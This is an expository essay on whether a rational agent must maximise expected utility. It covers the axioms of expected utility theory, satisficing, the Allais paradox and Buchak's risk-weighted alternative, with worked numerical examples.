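# Must a rational agent maximise expected utility? Consequences, principles and the definition of rationality

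## What does it mean to define rationality by consequences?

Rationality in action is a standard for telling sensible choices from foolish ones. On a common definition, a person acts rationally when she works out the probable benefits and drawbacks of her options, then does whatever best serves her ends. Philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on decision theory express this definition mathematically by saying that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which consists in taking suitable means to one's ends.

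Many sensible people seem not to maximise expected utility. They keep promises that leave them worse off, refuse to kill one person to save five, or cannot rank two careers. Anyone who defines rationality as maximising expected utility must hold either that these people are irrational or that they do maximise it after all.

The definition cannot by itself settle whether a rational agent must maximise expected utility. In the encyclopedia entry *Rationality*, Paul Weirich objects that it is too narrow, since rationality in the ordinary sense is reasonableness and also calls for justified beliefs and sensible goals. Weirich adds that the definition stipulates that rationality requires maximising utility, when this claim needs an argument. This second objection is persuasive. The definition is better treated as a thesis with separate parts, because an agent may accept some of them and reject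 others.

### The four claims

The definition combines four claims: an agent's ends are given, and so not open to rational criticism; options differ in merit only through their outcomes; each outcome counts in proportion to its probability; and the agent must choose the option with the best total.

David Hume put the claim about ends most famously in 1739, when he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The sociologist Max Weber called the corresponding kind of reasoning *Zweckrationalität*, the choice of means to ends that a person happens to have. He distinguished it from value rationality, which is acting on a principle whatever the consequences. *Rationality, instrumental* (Way, 2012) gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no step towards the goal. On Hume's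 view, whether to give up smoking in the first place is not a question for reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* points out that even the demand to take the means to one's ends is a norm, and that it binds people whether or not they care to comply. A philosopher who accepts no objective norms therefore has no obvious justification for keeping this one. Another worry is that if merely having an end gave a person a reason to pursue it, she could create a reason to do anything, however wicked or crazy, by adopting a suitable end. Many philosophers answer that a person can meet the demand either by taking the means or by giving up the end. On this reading, the demand applies to decent and wicked ends alike but gives nobody a reason to do something wicked.

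Decision theorists mostly don't take sides in this dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values and preferences are appropriate. A decision theorist can therefore agree with Weirich that it may be irrational to prefer a smaller good merely because it will arrive sooner, while holding that this criticism falls outside decision theory. The theory does require an agent to consider all her ends together. A woman who wants leisure but wants professional success more has reason to limit her leisure, even though no outside standard condemns it.

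What it means to judge options by their outcomes depends on what counts as an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when it might rain. She ends up dry but encumbered, dry and free, or wet, so each outcome is a short description of her state at the end. The encyclopedia's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* allows an outcome to include the act itself, along with the identity and motives of the person who performs it. On this broader view, "I kept my promise" can be part of the outcome of keeping a promise, and defining rationality as judging options by their outcomes excludes hardly anyone. If outcomes include as little as they do in the umbrella example, the definition excludes everyone who also cares how a result comes about.

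To bring in probability, decision theorists assign each outcome a number, its utility, and define the expected utility of an option A as

EU(A) = p₁ · U(o₁) + p₂ · U(o₂) + … + pₙ · U(oₙ)

where o₁ to oₙ are the outcomes that A might have, U(o₁) is the utility of the outcome o₁, and p₁ is the probability of that outcome if the agent chooses A. Suppose the walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and assigns 10 to being dry and free, 5 to being dry and encumbered and 0 to being wet. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 for certain. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

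If the three utilities are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes to leaving it. Utilities must therefore represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. With the first set of numbers, going from wet to encumbered is as big an improvement as going from encumbered to free. With the second set, it is only half as big. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

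### Jackson's drug case

The philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991 an example that shows what the weighing does. Jill, a physician, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty puts numbers to the case: +100 for a complete cure, +90 for partial relief and −100 for death. If drug A is sure to bring the relief, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure, then

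EU(A) = 1 × 90 = 90

EU(B) = EU(C) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

and Jill ought to prescribe drug A.

Even without the arithmetic, most people would say that Jill should choose drug A. The case matters because it rules out the alternative view that one should do whatever is most likely to be best. Jill knows that A is only second best, since either B or C is certain to beat it, but she should still choose it. She would gain only 10 by moving from relief to cure and lose 190 by moving from relief to death, so she would need to be more than 95% sure that B was the cure before B became the better choice.

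In one sense, Jill still ought to prescribe the drug that will in fact cure John, as a fully informed adviser would tell her to. But we would blame her for prescribing B even if it happened to cure him, and we would not blame her for prescribing A. Under the definition of rationality, whether a choice is rational depends on the probabilities the agent believes or, in another version, the probabilities her evidence supports. The two versions disagree only about people whose beliefs don't match their evidence.

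### Utility, utilitarianism and consequentialism

The theory takes its vocabulary from ethics, which causes confusion. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used "utility" for the amount of pleasure an act produces minus the amount of pain. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, recounts that economists abandoned this meaning because they had to suppose some rather exotic pleasures and pains to explain everyday actions as attempts to maximise pleasure. They dropped the psychology and kept the mathematics. Most decision theorists now use utility as a measure of preference, so an outcome has a higher utility for an agent if she prefers it, whatever her reasons.

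A selfish person and a saint can both maximise expected utility, and so can a parent who would die to save a child. Suppose the selfish man and the saint can each spend a sum of money on a lavish dinner or on a donation that has an 80% chance of reaching someone in need. He gives the dinner a utility of 10 and the donation 0, whether or not it arrives, so he maximises expected utility by buying the dinner. The saint gives the dinner a utility of 1, a donation that arrives 10 and one that goes astray 0. Donating therefore has an expected utility of 8 for her, so she maximises expected utility by giving the money away.

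Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everybody's. The expected utility formula does not commit an agent to this theory. Even a utilitarian has some freedom in applying it, because she may rank outcomes by total welfare without assigning them utilities in proportion to it. Suppose utility is the square root of total welfare. An even chance of 100 units or nothing then has an expected utility of 5, while 40 units for certain has about 6.3, so she takes the 40 even though the gamble offers 50 units on average. Deriving utilitarianism from expected utility theory requires further premises, and the economist John Harsanyi supplied one set. For a fixed population, a form of utilitarianism follows if one adds impartiality between persons and the principle that one should choose an option that is better for each person, taking uncertainty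 into account.

Consequentialism about choice is the principle that only an option's possible outcomes and their probabilities bear on whether to choose it. It does not specify whose good counts or how to combine the outcomes. Someone could judge every option by its outcomes alone and still depart from expected utility, either by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes or by regarding some as infinitely bad. Conversely, someone with strict moral rules might describe outcomes in enough detail, and rank them in such a way, that the expected utility formula gives the verdicts she wants.

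Jackson, in *Departing from consequentialism versus departing from decision theory*, asked whether departing from consequentialism is irrational in the same way as being more confident that two things are both true than that one of them is. The vocabulary that consequentialism and decision theory share tends to hide this question. Someone who reads "maximise utility" first as a truism about pursuing what one wants, and then as a ban on acting from principle, has moved from one idea to another without an argument.

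Whether a person has a utility function depends on the pattern of her preferences. If her preferences obey certain axioms, a representation theorem guarantees that some assignment of utilities makes her choices come out as maximising expected utility. Decision theorists disagree about what these utilities are. Realists think they measure something in the agent, such as the strength of her desires, while others think they merely summarise her preferences. This disagreement affects the definition of rationality more than people who use the definition usually admit. If a rational person weighs costs and benefits and then picks what best serves her ends, her utilities must exist before the choice and guide it. But if utilities only summarise her preferences, saying that she chose an option because it had the highest expected utility explains nothing, since the utilities were derived from her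 preferences.

### Must a rational agent calculate?

On the summary view, the theory does not require anyone to calculate before acting. Doyle says explicitly that a rational agent need not compute which option is best, as long as the option she takes is in fact the best by her preferences. A fixed habit can therefore be rational in the circumstances that suit it. A traveller abroad who copies a better-informed companion, assuming the companion is sensible and has similar tastes, may also choose very well without comparing any options.

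Moral philosophers, following R. Eugene Bales (1971), draw the same distinction between a criterion of right, which determines whether an act was the one to choose, and a decision procedure, a series of steps for arriving at a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the distinction with arithmetic. Peano's axioms define correct arithmetic for adults and children equally, but no one would teach children to add by reading them the axioms. Weirich's example is a chess player who spoils the pleasure of the game by spending hours on a move. The player may have used a foolish procedure to find a move that is excellent by the criterion.

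Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, uses a version of Jackson's own case to show how badly the formula can work as a procedure. Some utilitarians had turned to expected utility because nobody can know which act will actually turn out best. But to apply the formula, Jill must list her alternatives and every possible outcome of each, assign each outcome a value and a probability, multiply, add, and compare the sums. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and with doses and combinations Jill has well over a million alternatives. If an outcome is a whole future of the world, each alternative has thousands of possible outcomes, including futures in which the cured patient fathers a second Hitler. Jill would need all of these futures and their probabilities to work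 out expected utility, but only one future for each alternative to work out actual utility.

Part of the difficulty is that Feldman gives Jill the ends of a utilitarian, who cares about everything that happens until the end of time. A doctor whose ends, for this purpose, go no further than John's health can sort outcomes into cure, relief and death, and can then use the formula. The argument undermines one common reason for adopting expected utility as a standard, though it is no objection to the standard itself, since a standard can be correct and hard to apply. The usual case for judging Jill by her own probabilities is that she cannot act on advice to prescribe whichever drug happens to be the cure. If she cannot act on advice to maximise expected utility either, defenders of that standard need some other reason for it.

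The standard has its own difficulty, which Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, noticed in the 1960s. Suppose someone must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from mathematics, and the theory assumes that agents know whatever follows logically from what they know. To comply fully, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could take the cost of thinking into account. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. His suspicion is plausible because deciding how long to think is itself a decision that requires thought.

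### Good enough

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts from the effort that thinking takes. Simon criticised the textbook model of "economic man", who knows his options, has stable and complete preferences, and can calculate which option ranks highest. He found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity do such calculations, or could. Instead, they often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and look for an option that leads to a satisfactory one. An earlier memorandum of the same title (1953) includes two further features for which the idea became known. The chooser examines options in sequence and takes the first that meets a standard, or aspiration level, and this level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon called this satisficing.

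The method can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a chooser must examine. Simon tried it on chess positions in which eight moves by each player allowed about 10²⁴ legal variations, and found that a player looking for a clearly winning line needed to examine fewer than 100. The method also spares the chooser from estimating what it would take to get further information, the estimate that troubled Savage.

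If people satisfice, maximising does not describe how they decide, but it can still be the standard of rationality. Simon considered a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both satisfy him, yet surely a rational seller prefers the larger. Simon replied that the offers may come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Or his utility may rise so slowly above a certain price that simply dividing prices into good and bad approximates it fairly well. In both cases, satisficing is a sensible way to pursue the most one can get with limited knowledge and patience. Weirich similarly concludes that rationality may require ideal agents to maximise and real people to satisfice.

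In a harder case, the seller has both offers at once, from equally pleasant buyers, and takes $16,000 because it is enough. The philosopher Michael Slote has argued that perfectly rational people do behave like this, settling for what is good enough even when they know they could have something better. If Slote is right, the maximising claim fails as a standard too. A defender of the claim can look for some further end that the smaller price serves, perhaps avoiding greed, and count the seller as a maximiser after all. Sometimes there is such an end, but a defender who assumes one in every case, simply because the seller chose as he did, is no longer making a claim that a seller's conduct could contradict.

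Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, formalises the relation between satisficing and maximising. A satisficer accepts any option whose utility is at least as high as a threshold, which may vary from menu to menu. Maximising is the special case in which the threshold always equals the highest utility available. Lower thresholds can produce odd patterns. Suppose options w, x, y and z have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. Faced with all four, an agent with a threshold of 1 accepts x, y or z. Removing w makes the menu easier to survey, so the threshold rises to 3 and the agent accepts only z. The agent now rejects x even though no better option has been added, which a maximiser with fixed utilities would never do. Tyson's explanation is that the agent prefers z to x all along but fails to notice this when there are too many options to survey. On this account the pattern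 comes from limited attention, and the agent's underlying ranking is as orderly as any maximiser's.

### Whom the definition may exclude

Slote's contented seller rejects only the claim that one must choose the best total. Other agents reject other parts of the definition, but it is easy to misidentify them. Someone who turns down risky bets, for instance, may still be maximising expected utility. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper should not, because each extra ducat is worth less the more one already has. The expected utility formula accounts for this through the utilities it assigns to sums of money, but it does not account for a gambler who has already allowed for the value of money and still minds the spread between good and bad results.

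Outcomes in the table are meant in the thin sense, which covers only what the agent ends up with, not how she got it or what else she could have had. All of these agents can accept that ends are simply given.

| Agent | Typical choice | Claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-keeper | Will not kill an innocent person, even to save several others | Options differ only through their outcomes |
| Promise-keeper | Keeps her word although breaking it would now bring a better result | Options differ only through their outcomes; for her, a past act counts as well |
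| Polite guest | Takes the middle slice of cake while a larger one is on the plate, and would leave that same slice if it were the largest | Options differ only through their outcomes; for the guest, the other slices matter too |
| Person torn between two careers | Cannot rank the army and the priesthood, and a slightly higher army salary does not help | One must choose the best total; here no single total exists to compare |
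| Risk-averse gambler | Refuses a bet with the higher expected utility because of how badly it might end | Outcomes count in proportion to their probability; the gambler gives the worst ones more weight |

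## What do the axioms of expected utility demand, and may a rational agent break them?

The gambler who gives bad outcomes extra weight departs from the expected utility formula. To show that he is irrational, one needs a reason why anyone should follow the formula. The best-known attempt to give one is from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a few conditions on preferences, called axioms, and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. If every axiom is a requirement of rationality, the gambler must be breaking at least one such requirement.

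### The four axioms

The axioms apply to preferences between prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 75% chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 25% chance of one in Amsterdam. An outcome can itself be a prospect, as when a coin toss decides which of two raffle tickets someone gets. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that only the overall probabilities of the final outcomes matter, however many stages there are.

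Completeness requires that, of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how demanding this can be with a choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many sensible people could not rank these and would not call them equally good. Economists who identify preferences with choices think that everyone satisfies completeness, because everyone ends up choosing something. But if a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, a person can lack one, and whether that makes her irrational is a large, separate question.

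Transitivity is the axiom that an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. Suppose a buyer compares cars X and Y by their speed, Y and Z by their safety, and X and Z by their looks. She might like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, but prefer Z to X. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see nothing wrong with this, since different features can matter in different comparisons. John Broome replies that the merit of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes what the buyer gets, the car's description should include that change.

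Independence is the axiom that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. She must then prefer a coin toss that gives her Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails to one that gives her Bangkok on heads and Amsterdam on tails. The same must hold if we replace Amsterdam in both tosses with a fortune or a broken leg. The usual defence is that the coin lands only one way. If it lands tails, she gets the same thing from either toss, and if it lands heads, she does better with the toss that offers Cardiff. Someone who prefers red wine to white may still want white with fish, because she has them together. But the traveller never gets both the heads prize and the tails prize, so it is hard to see how one could improve or spoil the other.

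Continuity is the axiom that if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. It follows that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, yet they would cross the street, at a tiny risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Agents with absolute prohibitions may still have grounds for rejecting continuity, though such agents raise other problems.

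### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem depends on a way of measuring preferences that Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. Suppose the traveller ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. To find out how far Bangkok lies above Amsterdam, we offer her a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the chances until she finds the gamble as good as Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

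Now take a more complicated prospect, with a 40% chance of Bangkok, a 20% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. By independence, we can replace Bangkok with the gamble that matches it, and the prospect becomes neither better nor worse. Only Cardiff and Amsterdam then remain as possible results, and the overall chance of Cardiff is

0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.5

This sum is the expected utility of the original prospect. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has a matching gamble of this kind, so we can reduce any prospect to a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. By independence again, the traveller prefers a bigger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one. Completeness and transitivity ensure that these comparisons form a single ranking.

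The full theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and all the prospects built from them. An agent's preferences between these prospects obey the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. So an agent who breaks even one axiom has no such utility function.

The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. We could equally have given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then have to be 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. We can multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add a constant, but any other change would misrepresent some of the agent's preferences. These utilities can't be compared between people, because two travellers may have identical preferences over every possible gamble even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the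 other finds it only the least bad option.

### From description to advice

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent who obeys the axioms as maximising expected utility, but other descriptions fit her equally well. If the traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 1, 4 and 5, an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff has an expected utility of 3, which is less than Bangkok's 4. We could instead give the cities the values 2, 16 and 32, which are 2 raised to the power of each utility. We would then score a prospect by raising each outcome's value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The gamble scores √(2 × 32) = 8, which is less than Bangkok's 16. The two methods rank every prospect alike, because the score is always 2 raised to the power of the expected utility. So we could just as well describe the traveller as maximising a weighted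 product, and her preferences alone give her no reason to think in terms of weighted sums.

The theorem implies that a rational agent ought to maximise expected utility only if we also assume that she ought to obey the axioms. A once-popular argument avoided this assumption by claiming that people who maximise expected utility do better over a long run of gambles than those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such arguments lost favour as fewer theorists took utility to measure something real in the agent. If utilities only summarise an agent's preferences, a higher average utility is not a further benefit that she could want. The argument also relies on repeated gambles, whereas many important decisions come only once.

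Having consistent preferences also differs from taking suitable means to one's ends. Preferences can fit together in many ways, and perhaps not all of them amount to taking the means to one's ends. A person might also pursue her ends sensibly while her preferences fit together in a way that breaks one of the axioms. The theorem can obscure this difference, because anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described as pursuing something efficiently.

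### Savage and the source of probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has to form her own opinion about the weather. Even with good statistics for the region, she must judge how reliable they are and how well they apply to that day. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers her case too. Savage represented each option as an act that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and he derived probabilities from preferences between acts. If someone would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, and the prize is worth the same to her either way, she must think heads more likely. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his six axioms, she prefers acts with higher expected utility, calculated from a single probability function and from utilities as unique as von Neumann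 and Morgenstern's.

Savage used the sure-thing principle in place of independence. If two acts have the same outcome in certain states, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is.

Savage's theorem also requires the agent to have preferences about impossible acts. If lemonade is better on hot days, then "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" must count as separate outcomes. But the theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that yields lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. Describing outcomes in more detail creates more of these impossible acts.

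### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous challenge to independence in 1953. It consists of two choices. In the first, option A gives $1 million for certain, while option B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, option C gives an 11% chance of $1 million, option D gives a 10% chance of $5 million, and both otherwise give nothing. Most people choose A over B and D over C.

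To check these choices against expected utility, write U(0), U(1) and U(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If someone prefers A to B, then

U(1) > 0.10 · U(5) + 0.89 · U(1) + 0.01 · U(0)

and subtracting 0.89 · U(1) from both sides gives

0.11 · U(1) > 0.10 · U(5) + 0.01 · U(0)

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10 · U(5) + 0.90 · U(0) > 0.11 · U(1) + 0.89 · U(0)

and subtracting 0.89 · U(0) from both sides gives

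0.10 · U(5) + 0.01 · U(0) > 0.11 · U(1)

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so no utility function over sums of money fits both choices. This includes functions like Bernoulli's, in which extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot.

The conflict with independence is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles the prizes.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
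|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5m | nothing |

Within each choice, the last column is the same for both options, so by independence it should make no difference. Without that column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

People who choose A and D can usually explain why. When they could have a million dollars for certain, a chance of a bigger prize does not seem worth even a small risk of leaving with nothing. When they will probably leave with nothing anyway, they may as well try for the bigger prize. Many people find this reasoning sensible but also find independence compelling in the abstract, which is why the case counts as a paradox.

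We cannot tell from the choices alone which axiom has failed. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi accounted for them by keeping independence and dropping the assumption that the agent can compare any two options. Suppose U(0) = 0 and U(1) = 1. Then A is at least as good as B if U(5) is no more than 1.1, and D is at least as good as C if U(5) is no less than 1.1. An agent whose values leave U(5) unsettled between, say, 1.05 and 1.2 can rank neither pair. If she may choose any option that is best for some value of U(5) in that range, she may choose A and then D. This is a plausible account of someone who feels torn, but it does not fit the many people who say they definitely prefer A to B and D to C.

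### An agent who cares only about outcomes

Decision theorists usually explain caution about money by saying that each extra dollar adds less utility. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this explanation can be wrong. One person loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys a second cup as much as the first but is reluctant to risk a guaranteed cup. Both would rather have one cup than toss a coin for two cups or none. To represent either of them as maximising expected utility, we must say that the second cup adds less utility than the first, which is false of the person who enjoys both cups equally.

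Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that the usual explanation also has absurd consequences for larger bets. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she was. If she maximises expected utility, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars. Many people would refuse the small bet but accept the large one.

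Allais himself thought that people care about how widely a prospect's utilities spread as well as about their average. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a different theory in a 2013 book. On her view, an agent has an attitude to risk as well as utilities and probabilities. This attitude determines how much weight she gives to what happens in the better cases compared with the worse ones. Buchak represents it by a risk function r, which assigns a weight to every probability. If we list an option's outcomes from the worst, o₁, to the best, oₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

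REU = U(o₁) + r(q₂) · [U(o₂) − U(o₁)] + … + r(qₙ) · [U(oₙ) − U(oₙ₋₁)]

where q₂ is the probability of getting o₂ or something better, and so on up to qₙ. The agent begins with the worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement, after multiplying it by the weight for her chance of getting at least that much. The weights start at r(0) = 0, end at r(1) = 1 and never go down in between. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1, only the worst outcome counts.

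Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, uses the name Rhoda for an agent whose risk function is r(p) = p². For Rhoda, a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value. Suppose she assigns utility 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. Then

REU(A) = 1

REU(B) = 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

REU(C) = 0 + 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

REU(D) = 0 + 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

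and she chooses A and D. With the same utilities, someone who maximised expected utility would choose B, which has an expected utility of 1.09 against 1 for A, and would then choose D as well.

The calculation matches the reason people give. In both choices, the riskier option offers Rhoda a 10% chance of moving up from $1 million to $5 million, which is worth 0.01 to her. It also lowers her chance of winning at least $1 million by one percentage point. A drop from 100% to 99% loses her 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, which is more than the gain. A drop from 11% to 10% loses her only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021.

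Rhoda considers only the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A million dollars has the same utility for her whichever option it comes from. She has no rule against gambling, she anticipates no regret, and she is indifferent between any two options that offer the same chances of the same sums. She therefore satisfies consequentialism about choice as fully as an expected utility maximiser does, yet she breaks independence. So an agent can judge options by their outcomes without maximising expected utility. Consequentialism about choice restricts what an agent may consider, and independence also restricts how she may combine those considerations, since each outcome has to contribute the same amount whatever else might have happened.

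Anyone who chooses between gambles needs some way of combining the possible outcomes into a single judgement. Taking the average is one way and Rhoda's weighting is another. Neither is itself an outcome, so the objection that Rhoda cares about something besides outcomes, namely the shape of the gamble, would apply equally to someone who takes the average.

As Briggs (2015) explains in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of the book, Buchak offers the theory as a rival account of how an ideally rational agent takes means to her ends, not as an account of human weakness. The theory has its own representation theorem. Buchak replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker axiom and shows that we can represent any agent who obeys the resulting set of axioms as maximising risk-weighted expected utility, with a unique probability function, a unique risk function and utilities that are unique in the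 usual sense. So if having such a theorem were enough to make a way of choosing rational, Rhoda's would be rational too.

Rhoda can be indifferent between two options and yet prefer either one to letting a coin toss decide between them. Suppose she can have 25 units of utility for certain or bet on a fair coin for 100 units or nothing. The bet is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her, so she is indifferent. If another coin toss decides which of the two she gets, she has a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 25 and a 25% chance of 100, which is worth only 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75 to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory, defended by Bottomley and Williamson in 2024, that also departs from expected utility but does not have this result. Someone who finds Rhoda's attitude to the extra toss unreasonable can therefore reject Buchak's theory without accepting independence.

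Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, question whether the theory accounts for the choices that most people make. They argue that it applies only in the "grand world", where outcomes include everything that matters to the agent, and that it is hard to recover the Allais choices there. A person who takes the certain million still faces uncertainty about other things, such as health and relationships, so option A is also a gamble and loses the advantage of certainty. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, had offered two answers to an earlier version of the criticism, but Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with both. If they are right, the theory may not explain why real people choose A and D. Rhoda's case would still show that the two commitments are separate, because we can stipulate that she cares only about the three sums of money.

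### Can expected utility take Rhoda back?

Some defenders of expected utility reply that the Allais problem leaves something out of the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million brings regret, so it is a worse outcome than winning nothing with option D. Once we give it a utility of its own, the contradiction disappears. With Rhoda's utilities for the other outcomes, A beats B if

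1 > 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × U(nothing, with regret)

which requires the utility of nothing with regret to be below −9. The regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as a million dollars is good. Some people may feel such regret, but Rhoda feels none and chooses A anyway.

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, offers a more general reply, which does not depend on regret. He argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. His method is to treat the same sum of money as a different outcome in each option that might yield it, so that "$1 million from A" and "$1 million from B" can have different utilities. To find these new utilities, which Buchak writes as utility*, we take the amount that an outcome contributes to the option's risk-weighted total and divide it by the outcome's probability. In option B,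 $1 million contributes 0.99² − 0.10² = 0.9701. Dividing by its probability, 0.89, gives a utility* of 1.09. By the same method, $5 million has a utility* of 0.2 and nothing has 0. The ordinary expected utility formula then gives

0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9901

which is exactly Rhoda's value for B. Since this works for every option, we can describe Rhoda as maximising expected utility*.

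Buchak had argued that no redescription of this sort would be consistent, because two outcomes with the same utility can be listed in either order when we rank outcomes from worst to best, and their new utilities would depend on which we listed first. Pettigrew avoids the problem by grouping such outcomes together, and Buchak accepts that this works. Her remaining objection is about what the new utilities mean. In option B, $5 million has a much lower new utility than $1 million, although Rhoda would much rather have $5 million. The order of the new utilities also depends on where we set the zero of the original scale, which ought to make no difference. If we subtract 1 from all of Rhoda's original utilities, her preferences between options stay the same, but the order of the new utilities changes.

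| Outcome in option B | Original utility | Utility* | Original utility minus 1 | Utility* after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.99 |
| $1 million | 1 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| $5 million | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |

If there is any fact about whether Rhoda prefers $5 million from B to $1 million from B, utility* cannot represent it. This is a serious objection, because utilities are supposed to represent how an agent ranks outcomes.

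The redescription also removes most of what independence ruled out. Once $1 million from A and $1 million from B are different outcomes, the two options no longer share a prize on tickets 12 to 100, so independence does not apply. A cruder redescription would accommodate any ranking of options that we can express in numbers. We could give every outcome of an option a utility* equal to the option's score, and its expected utility* would then equal that score. Even ranking options by the number of letters in their names would count as maximising expected utility*. Pettigrew's method is less permissive, because he calculates the new utilities from Rhoda's original utilities, her probabilities and her risk function. But all the restrictions on her preferences then come from Buchak's theory, and the expected utility formula adds none.

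We also could not measure the new utilities in the way that von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the traveller's. We would have to ask Rhoda how she ranks "$5 million from B" as a certainty, but its description makes it a prize that B yields only one time in ten. The same problem arises with getting "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day.

A defender of the axioms can try to limit redescription. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of expected utility theory, proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when a rational agent must be indifferent between them. If a rational agent must be indifferent between $1 million from A and $1 million from B, we may not redescribe Rhoda's outcomes as Pettigrew does, and she breaks independence. If a rational agent may prefer one to the other, we may redescribe them, and independence gives Rhoda no reason to change her choices. To apply this rule, we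 must first decide what it is reasonable to care about, and the four axioms do not settle that.

If Pettigrew's redescription succeeds after all, he and Buchak agree about which preferences between the actual options are rational, because maximising risk-weighted expected utility becomes a special case of maximising expected utility. Orthodox theorists can then keep their theory, but only by giving up their objection to people who choose A and D.

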